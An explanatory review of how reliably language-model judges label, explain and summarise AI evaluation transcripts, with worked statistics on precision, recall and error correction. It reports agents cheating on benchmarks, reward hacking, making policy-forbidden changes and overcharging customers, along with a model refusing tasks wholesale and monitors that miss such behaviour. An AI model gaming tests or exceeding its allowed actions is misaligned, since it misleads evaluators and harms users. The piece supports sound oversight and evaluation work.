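# How far to trust language models' interpretations of AI evaluation results without human review

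## What does a language model do when it interprets evaluation results?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave, and a benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that different groups can reuse. Interpreting an evaluation means stating what its results mean. These statements range from a label on one test run ("the system refused this task") to the conclusion of a report ("this model is the better programmer"). People used to make them themselves, but language models now make many of them, often without anyone checking them against the evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation results shape decisions about releasing, funding and deploying AI systems. A wrong interpretation can therefore have consequences well outside the group that ran the test.

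### What an evaluation produces

Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools to complete a task. The software that supplies an agent's tools, prompts and memory is called the scaffold. A 2025 case study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a typical setup. AISI gave nine models 71 cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent had to find a hidden string of text called the flag. Each agent had a Linux machine and five tools, one of which checked proposed flags. The model wrote a message and called a tool, the scaffold returned the tool's output, and this repeated until the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

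What remains afterwards is a set of scores, a transcript of every attempt and a record of the settings.

The score for one attempt is usually a pass or a fail, and the evaluators have to choose how to combine the attempts. AISI reports the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten tries, which was 55% for the newest model from each of two developers. Kirgis and colleagues estimate the share of tasks on a customer-service benchmark that an agent would solve five times out of five. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would score 99.9% on the first measure and 3% on the second.

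A transcript, also called a log, records the instructions, the model's own text, its tool calls and the tools' output from one run. Most of AISI's transcripts were between 100 and 800 messages long. Transcripts often show why a model got its score. Roughly 30% of the transcripts from one model in the study, B4, were about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had not tried those tasks, so its failures were not evidence about its skill. Refusals are one of several reasons a score can misrepresent a model's ability.

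The settings include the model version, the company serving it, the exact evaluation code, the prompts and the limits on effort. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators keep these settings with the full logs and tag every run as debugging, development or final. The guidance draws on the work of the network's members (nine countries and the European Union).

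### The five jobs

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Language models now do five jobs in the last stage.

The simplest task is labelling transcripts. A language model that labels or scores another system's output is a judge, and researchers call it a scanner when it searches transcripts for a pattern. AISI's scanner, built on GPT-4.1, received one message at a time with a statement such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", and had to say whether the message contained that statement or an equivalent. A keyword search can do some of this work, and it was enough to confirm B4's refusals. But in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*,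 a guide to transcript analysis, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and missed refusals in other wording. They then used a judge that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

The model's second job is to summarise behaviour. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool whose judges divide a long run into phases and label each one. They applied it to an agent that had to produce a machine-learning paper, and found mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of generating hypotheses. No single message contains that finding, so a person who doubts it has to consider what is missing from the whole run, rather than open one passage as they could to check a label.

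The third job is explaining failures. Dubois and colleagues describe pasting a transcript into a chat window and asking why the agent failed, or where it departed from a known solution. The answer is a causal claim even when it looks like a description, because it implies that the agent would have done better without the mistake. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) automates this job with a judge that samples failed cases and sorts them into types of error, such as invented facts or faulty logic.

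Their system also does the remaining two jobs, analysing scores and writing the report. It chooses benchmarks and metrics from a request in ordinary language, calculates the results, breaks them down by category and writes a diagnosis. Shen and colleagues tried it on 100 requests, and it produced a complete, runnable plan for 84. But they stopped each trial just before running the model under evaluation, so the experiment tested whether the system could set up an evaluation, not whether its diagnoses would be right.

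*TraceSIR* (2026) presents a group of cooperating agents that write reports on transcripts, and a scheme for scoring those reports. The correctness of the errors identified, the account of root causes and the report's structure each carry a fifth of the marks. A well-organised report could therefore score 80 out of 100 even if its account of root causes were worthless.

In a fully automated chain, each step takes its input from an earlier one. Labels become counts, counts become a comparison, and the comparison becomes a paragraph. A sentence such as "most failures came from poor planning" is therefore several steps removed from the labels it is based on.

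### Why people hand the work over

The main reason evaluators use language models to read transcripts is volume. AISI tested nine models on 71 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and got 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all once, or more than two years of full-time work. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times at a cost of about $40,000 and collected 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They used language models to inspect the logs from four of their nine benchmarks.

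Individual runs have also become longer. The paper-writing run that Pilditch and colleagues examined came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from work the main agent delegated to sub-agents. Human reviewers' time cannot grow at that rate. Using a model as a judge is cheap by comparison. AISI paid about £30 to run one scanner over 90 long transcripts.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that delegating to a judge risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". They say a judge adds more text to interpret and can overstate its confidence. The analyst also has to choose the judge, the wording of its instructions and the unit it labels, and several defensible choices can together produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce.

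### Levels of review, and how to measure a judge

Human review here means that a person checks an interpretation against the underlying evidence. Reading a finished report and finding it plausible does not count.

In a spot check, a person compares some of the interpretations with the evidence. AISI's researchers spot-checked a few positive and negative results from their scanners and wrote that statistical validation would have been better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a more systematic version, in which evaluators compare a judge's output with human labels on a representative sample. This gives them an error rate, which they couldn't get from a few convenient examples. In a full review, a person checks every interpretation. The Network says manual review at scale "is not always feasible", but it can work on a small set. Kirgis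 and colleagues had judges look for wrongly graded tasks in a 50-task benchmark, then checked the resulting questions by hand.

Checking the cases a judge flagged doesn't show how many it missed, so evaluators use two measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge flagged. Suppose that agents cheated in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and that a judge flags 40 transcripts, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Some studies combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 67%. The judge's accuracy is 97%, but a judge that never flagged anything would still reach 95%. To estimate recall, a person has to read some of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, as Dubois and colleagues advise.

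Consistency, which measurement science calls reliability, means getting the same answer on a repeat or from another judge. Validity means that the answer is correct. The judge in the example could flag the same 40 transcripts every time, and so be perfectly consistent, but still miss 20 cases of cheating. Pilditch and colleagues write of their own tool that stable labels and agreement between judges do not establish validity, which requires comparing the labels with the truth, usually an expert's checked judgement.

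Validity also applies to the test itself. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test.

### One sentence, four claims

Suppose agent A solves 62 of 100 coding tasks and agent B solves 58, with one attempt per task. A language model with access to the scores and transcripts writes, "A is the stronger coding agent because it plans better." That sentence contains four claims, and each needs different evidence.

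**The numbers.** The sentence depends on the figures 62 and 58 but does not state them. Checking them requires provenance (a record linking each figure to the run that produced it) and evidence that both agents had the same tasks, grader and limits. A short program can do this if the records are good. If the 58 came from a debugging run, the other three claims are no longer supported.

**The comparison.** "Stronger" implies that A would probably stay ahead if someone repeated the test with fresh tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move in such a repeat. For a share *p* of *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 4.9 points for each agent. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the two squared errors added together, a formula that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of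 AI Evaluations* (2025) sets out:

√(4.9² + 4.9²) ≈ 6.9 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 4 ± 13.6, or about −10 to +18. The results are compatible with a large lead for A or a substantial lead for B.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty in the gap if both agents took the same 100 tasks. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, and comparing the agents task by task removes much of that shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends this paired method wherever practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. The table applies this rule to A and B, and adds the most favourable case for A, in which it solves everything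 B solves and four more tasks.

| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent runs | 6.9 points | −10 to +18 |
| Same tasks, Wang's rule of thumb | 4.9 points | −6 to +14 |
| Same tasks, A solves all of B's and four more | 2.0 points | +0.2 to +7.8 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and it should not persuade anyone because it rests on only four tasks. If each disagreement between the agents were a coin toss, all four would favor the same agent one time in eight. *Position* (2025) argues against using normal-approximation intervals like these for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation makes little difference in the first row, where Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small samples, gives about −9 to +17.

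To distinguish a four-point gap from zero, the evaluators would need roughly 1,150 tasks with independent runs, or 570 under Wang's rule. Repeating the same 100 tasks averages out what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it doesn't reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

The term "coding agent" generalises the claim from 100 tasks to coding as a whole. More tasks of the same kind would not be enough to support this, since they might all be short bug fixes. The evidence has to show that the tasks represent the work in question, that the agents solved them by legitimate means, and that the ranking holds on other benchmarks and in realistic use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark. A and B are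 also each a model plus a scaffold, so A's lead could come from a better scaffold rather than a better model.

The causal claim, "because it plans better", requires a definition of good planning that a judge can apply to a transcript, and human labels to show that the judge applies it correctly. It also requires evidence that A plans better by that definition and that runs with good planning succeed more often. Even this would not show that planning causes success, because agents may plan well mainly on tasks they already find easy. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Here the evaluators could remove A's planning step, or give A's plans to B, and hold everything else fixed. They would also need more tasks, because by Wang's rule an experiment on the same 100 could not distinguish an effect of less than about ten points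 from noise.

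## How accurately do models label what happened in a transcript?

Model judges agree with people well over 90% of the time on some labels, but on others they are barely more accurate than a rule that gives every transcript the same label. Their accuracy depends largely on whether the transcript alone has enough information to determine the label.

### From transcript to label

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used language-model judges to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the work, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice, for example by looking up the answer online. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how its transcript review tool labels a transcript.

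The evaluators start with a rubric for each benchmark that lists the known ways to cheat, gives examples of what does and doesn't count under each, and has an "other" category for anything unforeseen. A separate flag marks cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution.

The tool puts this rubric into a prompt with the transcript and information from outside the transcript, including the original grader's score and the intended solution (for a SWE-bench task, the official code fix). Without that outside information, a judge would have to guess whether an unusual solution was illegitimate.

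Three reviewer models then each return a structured, machine-readable answer. For every category that applies, the answer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to the passage. The tool combines the three scores, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is 5 or more, so scores of 8, 6 and 1 would count.

When a model gives a confidence score, the evaluator chooses the threshold for flagging a transcript. A higher threshold usually removes false flags but misses more real cases. Models use confidence scales differently, so a score of 5 out of 10 does not mean a 50% chance of being right. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models how likely it was that a response contained reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. At a threshold of 50%,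 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2% of the clean responses, and GPT-5 Nano 35%.

### Checking only the flags

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5, running in a transcript-analysis tool called Docent, to label runs on four benchmarks. They wrote rubrics for six kinds of behaviour on each benchmark. They then checked some of the labels by hand, reading at least 30 flagged runs for one rubric on each of three benchmarks.

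| Benchmark | What the judge flagged | Runs checked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench (web research) | Breaking an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | Verifying a result | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench (airline customer service) | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

They measured precision and not recall because false positives are much easier to check than false negatives in long, complex transcripts. A person checking a flag knows what to look for and often where to look. The same person has to read an entire unflagged transcript to confirm that it contains no broken instruction, and if the behaviour is rare, most of the transcripts they read won't contain it.

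So a flag from one of these three rubrics is usually right, but the judge's recall is unknown. The perfect score may also be partly luck, since a judge with a true precision of 90% would get 31 flags in a row right about 4% of the time. The check covered three of 24 rubrics, and it did not include those behind the leaderboard's finding that agents met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

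### Which labels go well and which go badly

Models label concrete events most accurately. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) used a model judge to label transcripts in which one agent could do another a favour. Two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks independently, then settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on 98% of tasks for what the agent did (carry out the favour, approve it, refuse or take no action), and on 96% for whether the other agent had asked directly. It did slightly worse, at 92%, on whether a completed favour was requested or volunteered.

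Labels that depend on how a benchmark is supposed to work are much harder to get right. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compares scanners for four kinds of flaw with human grades, on benchmarks that included tasks held back from development. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4 as the scanner. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the scanner leaves unflagged.

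| Flaw | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 86% | 62% | 0.74 |
| The agent had access to the answer | 70% | 84% | 39% | 0.50 |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 97% | 37% | 0.30 |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 89% | 16% | 0.27 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanner, the F1 score for broken tools was only 0.14. Commands fail constantly in agent transcripts, and whether a failure is a flaw in the benchmark depends on what its designers intended. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often labelled the resulting errors as a broken tool. Both scanners also flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, for access to hidden information, probably because the task is to find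 such information. The leaderboard also applies its rubric for environmental obstacles to CORE-Bench, so that rubric's results deserve more caution than those of the three rubrics that Kapoor and colleagues checked.

Some of these mistakes look fixable, since Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise their scanners and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do. The human grades are also imperfect. The graders could see the scanners' output while grading the test set, which may have pulled their grades towards it, and they often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

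In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles every case correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of those runs. This gave exact labels without human annotation. One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting these faults.

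The same model did far better when it received every step and an instruction to check each one. It caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise to the customer. A judge can therefore label one kind of fault accurately and still miss most cases of another in the same transcripts.

A rubric can also lack a category for the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink, whose built-in judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge's free-text notes described a fault in the order confirmation or shopping cart in 114 of 220 conversations. In 113 of those, the judge recorded it as a brand voice problem. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the software's pass/fail check did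 not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

That judge had particular trouble with faults that involve several turns. It was better at spotting a reply in the wrong language than at noticing that "confirm my order" referred to a proposal three turns earlier. Quan and colleagues found a similar gap in judges that detect reward hacking. Their best judges had an AUROC of about 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen case of reward hacking would get a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response about 96% of the time. But on two collections of multi-turn transcripts with tool use, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. The number of turns may not be the cause, because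 those collections also differ from the rest in their tasks, length and labelling methods. The study also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which include many of the runs that people most want models to review.

Human annotators sometimes disagree about the correct label. For *ScopeBench* (2026), five annotators labelled 100 transcripts for whether an agent had overstepped the limits of its assignment. They were unanimous on 68, and the model judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Its specificity against the majority label was only 65%, but in eight of its nine false positives, one or two annotators had also seen a violation. Better judges won't remove this kind of disagreement, though a more precise definition of the label might.

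The choice of cases can make a judge look worse or better than it is. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. Each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases, but the researchers had chosen mostly difficult ones. Neither figure estimates accuracy on ordinary transcripts.

### When the conversation goes well and the action is wrong

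The most worrying results come from overall verdicts on whether an agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 customer-service episodes from tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change a database. A written policy governs which changes it may make. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the outcome with an answer key. Companies that deploy such agents usually have no answer key, so Im also had GPT-4.1-mini judge the episodes from their transcripts.

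The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

Benchmark scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They assessed separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. After Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels for correct handling 82% of the time. The judge matched them 58% of the time, compared with 57% for simply passing every episode.

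Nearly all of the judge's errors were too lenient. In 39.9% of episodes it passed an agent that human graders had failed, and in 1.8% it did the reverse. It passed all 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. It still passed all 11 when Im added the policy to its prompt, and it passed 10 when it received full transcripts instead of shortened ones.

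A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. But someone has to record in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the rule missed 25 episodes in which an expected change happened with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels for correct handling 74% of the time and passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy to its prompt made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct in every respect.

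Eleven cases are too few for a precise miss rate, and both annotators came from the same organisation. They also found policy compliance hard to judge, agreeing on 65% of episodes at first and 74% after clarifying the criterion. None of the four main evaluators did better than calling every episode compliant. The contrast with the concrete labels is still useful. A single pass/fail verdict mixes whether an agent cancelled a reservation, which a program can read from the log, with whether it should have done so, which depends on the policy and the customer's circumstances.

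### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can use algebra to correct the overall rate, but not the individual labels. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Let θ be the true share of transcripts that contain some behaviour, and *p* the share that the judge flags. Some flags are real cases, which the judge catches at a rate equal to its recall (statisticians call this sensitivity). The rest are clean transcripts, which it flags at a rate of 1 − specificity. So:

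*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

*p* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate:

**θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 120 of 1,000 transcripts. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65, or about 10.8%. That means roughly 108 real cases, of which the judge flagged about 75. The other 45 or so flags are false positives, about 5% of the 892 clean transcripts.

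The raw figure of 12% was close to the true rate only because 45 false flags roughly offset 32 missed cases. Someone who used the 120 flagged transcripts to explain the behaviour would be including 45 in which it didn't happen.

The estimate also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the estimated true rate would be 3.3%, and about 97 of the 120 flags would be false. At 88%, the estimate would be zero. Specificity has to be measured against human labels, and a small set of labels can't measure it precisely enough. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 clean transcripts, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. In this example, that uncertainty alone puts the true rate anywhere between about 1% and 15%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the confidence interval for the corrected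 result.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives matter most when the behaviour is rare, because nearly all the transcripts are then clean. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of all runs were faulty, as few as 55% of the runs it flagged could actually be faulty.

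The same problem affects CAISI's results. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. They call these figures lower bounds, which allows for cases the judges missed. But the figures are lower bounds only if the flagged cases are real, and judges that wrongly flagged one clean transcript in every 1,000 could produce the 0.1% figure even if no cheating had occurred.

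The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Im's figures imply that GPT-4.1-mini caught only about 8% of the episodes that people marked as failures, and wrongly marked about 3% of the rest as failures. The denominator is then about 0.045, so an error of one percentage point in the observed failure rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points. If a judge flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is.

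The formula allows the behaviour to be more or less common in new transcripts than in the human-labelled ones, but it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and there is often little evidence that they do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 labelled pairs, then used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The larger set included comparisons between two human reviewers, which the labelled set did not, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates carried over plausible but untested. Such an assumption could be badly wrong, as the drop in recall that Quan and colleagues found on multi-turn transcripts shows. The same risk arises when an evaluator compares two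 agents, if the judge labels one agent's transcripts less accurately than the other's.

### Estimating the judge's error and the main result together

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute instead put the judge's errors and the main result into one statistical model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and the institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives a shorter account for non-specialists.

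Suppose that models A and B each answer the same 50 questions, and that a person and a judge both grade all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The statistical model assumes that an underlying score lies behind each grade:

underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and the model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B, so the difference between the judge's grading and the person's is 2β₁, and A's lead over B is 2β₂. The analysis also estimates the cut-off points that convert the underlying score into a grade. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single number. In the researchers' simulated example, the judge graded more harshly than the person but A still scored higher than B, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

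The comparison between models A and B remains valid if a judge is equally harsh to both, but not if it is harsh only to B. The analyst can test for uneven harshness by adding a term for each combination of grader and model, which can also show whether a judge favours models from its own family. This test requires human grades for both A and B, because without them the analyst can't tell whether the judge is unfair to B or B's answers are worse.

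The worked examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large judges' errors are in practice. The basic model also estimates shifts in grading, not sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, a person would find the behaviour in 10.8% and the judge would flag 12%, so the estimated shift would be small even though 45 of the 120 flags were wrong. Adding terms for individual items can expose some such disagreements, but these terms are hard to estimate from one label per grader per transcript. For yes-or-no labels, evaluators still need to compare the judge with a person transcript by transcript and count the errors in each direction.

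## Can a model explain why an agent failed or why a score changed?

An explanation is harder to establish than a label, because it claims not only what happened in a run but also what would have happened if something had been different. Current models can often find a change that makes a failed run succeed. They are much less reliable at identifying the step where people think a long run went wrong, partly because people disagree about which step that is and partly because many failures can't be traced to a single step.

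### Where a failure can come from

When an agent fails a coding task, the model may lack the skill, or it may have refused to try. The scaffold may have given it a broken tool, the machine may have lacked a software package, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer. The score is the same in every case, so it can't be used to identify the cause. The transcript may not be enough either, because a transcript that ends when the agent submits its answer doesn't show how the grader handled that answer.

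Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, compared their findings with reports from evaluation organisations, and sorted the problems into three classes. Threats to internal validity make a score misrepresent the agent's ability. They can raise the score, as when coding agents found a bug's fix in a later version of the project, or lower it, as when a tool is missing. Threats to external validity include time limits that cut off slow agents. Threats to safety evaluation are harmful actions that a good score can hide, such as charging a customer more than double the correct amount.

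In several of their cases, something outside the model caused the low score. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers led evaluators to underestimate the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. In a third evaluation, the benchmark told the agent to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much information as possible. A judge that read only the transcripts could have attributed all of these problems to the agent. The missing packages are also a tested cause, because installing them raised the score.

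### When the benchmark is at fault

Kirgis and colleagues looked for such problems in the 50 airline tasks of TAU-bench, using results from 13 models. Their measure of consistency, five passes out of five, is called pass^5. If an agent passed *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass^5 = C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *n*, and C(*c*, 5) is the number of those choices that contain only passes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that passes nine of ten attempts on a task gets 126/252, or 50%, and one that passes eight gets 22%. Occasional failures therefore lower the score sharply, whatever their cause.

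The researchers found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded these tasks, average pass^5, a measure of the agents' consistency, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was only about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). We would expect a rate that low if a correct agent could not pass them, but excluding any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass consistently would raise the average by about as much. The researchers had also used very low success rates as a signal when they developed their rubric. The doubling therefore adds little support for their explanation beyond the manual check of each task. Repairing the 25 tasks and running the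 agents on them again would test the explanation directly.

The same study measured how well models tell a flawed task from an agent's error. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key. The models were told to blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably followed the user's instructions, and had failed because of a flaw in the task. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 flawed tasks, and Sonnet identified 24. But GPT-5 also blamed the benchmark for failures on 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Sonnet did so on 9.

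The human check started from automated findings, which may have inflated its agreement with the models. But a separate manual review by Amazon produced similar results. It flagged 24 tasks, of which GPT-5 had flagged 22 and Sonnet all 24. The two human reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. On this benchmark, the models were useful for finding suspect tasks but too often attributed the agent's failures to the tasks.

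*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of check to 168 benchmarks. Its auditor, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads a task's instructions, environment, tests and reference answer, and must cite evidence for each problem it reports. A problem counts as major if it makes the task unsolvable. The auditor reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

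Those percentages count the auditor's findings, and people checked only a small sample of them. Expert reviewers examined 56 of the major findings, from 12 prominent benchmarks. They confirmed 73% under a strict standard, or 91% if partly correct findings count. If the strict figure held for every flagged task, about 19% of all tasks would have a real major flaw, not counting any the auditor missed. But the sample provides little evidence about the other 156 benchmarks.

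The auditor missed some known problems in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 problems. A version of the auditor that used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read recorded runs found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

The auditor's precision is far above the 16% that Mohl and colleagues found for a scanner looking for broken tools in transcripts. The tasks differ, but the auditor could open the tests and environment files, which often contain the evidence for this kind of cause. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. As with TAU-bench, the rise alone doesn't show that the tasks were flawed, because removing tasks that were only hard could also raise the average.

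### Finding the step that went wrong

To test what they call failure attribution, researchers give a model the transcript of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure or, in a system of several agents, which agent was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which annotators had marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

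Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the original results as 25.5% and 8.8% exact-step accuracy on the collection's two parts. The best published methods they list reach about 52% and 28%. They also report that 81.1% of the 143 transcripts in TRAIL, another collection from 2025, contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. When a run contains four errors, there may be no single right answer about which one caused the failure.

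Failures are harder to diagnose in longer runs. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The runs typically continued for another 48 steps after the decisive error. Their best method uses a model to summarise parts of the run, retrieve the original text of suspicious steps and check whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the best of five other methods. Stronger models did somewhat better on a subset of 200 runs, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.0% and Kimi K3 31.5%.

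The method correctly named the responsible role (such as planner or checker) in 51.1% of runs, but a rule that always blamed the role most often at fault in each source of runs would have been right 40.3% of the time.

People find the task difficult too. When two annotators labelled the same run independently, they chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The final labels went through further expert review, so they should be better than a single annotator's, but a model that disagrees with a final label has not necessarily misunderstood the run.

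Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In some, the agents tried several strategies and made a different mistake in each. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In others still, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

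Accuracy also depends on what the log contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what each agent received and what it produced in 220 failures. A model-based agent given these full records found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases when it also had the correct answer to the task, and in 26.1% when it did not. When the researchers instead removed the agents' inputs and the background information about the task and system, accuracy fell to about 17%.

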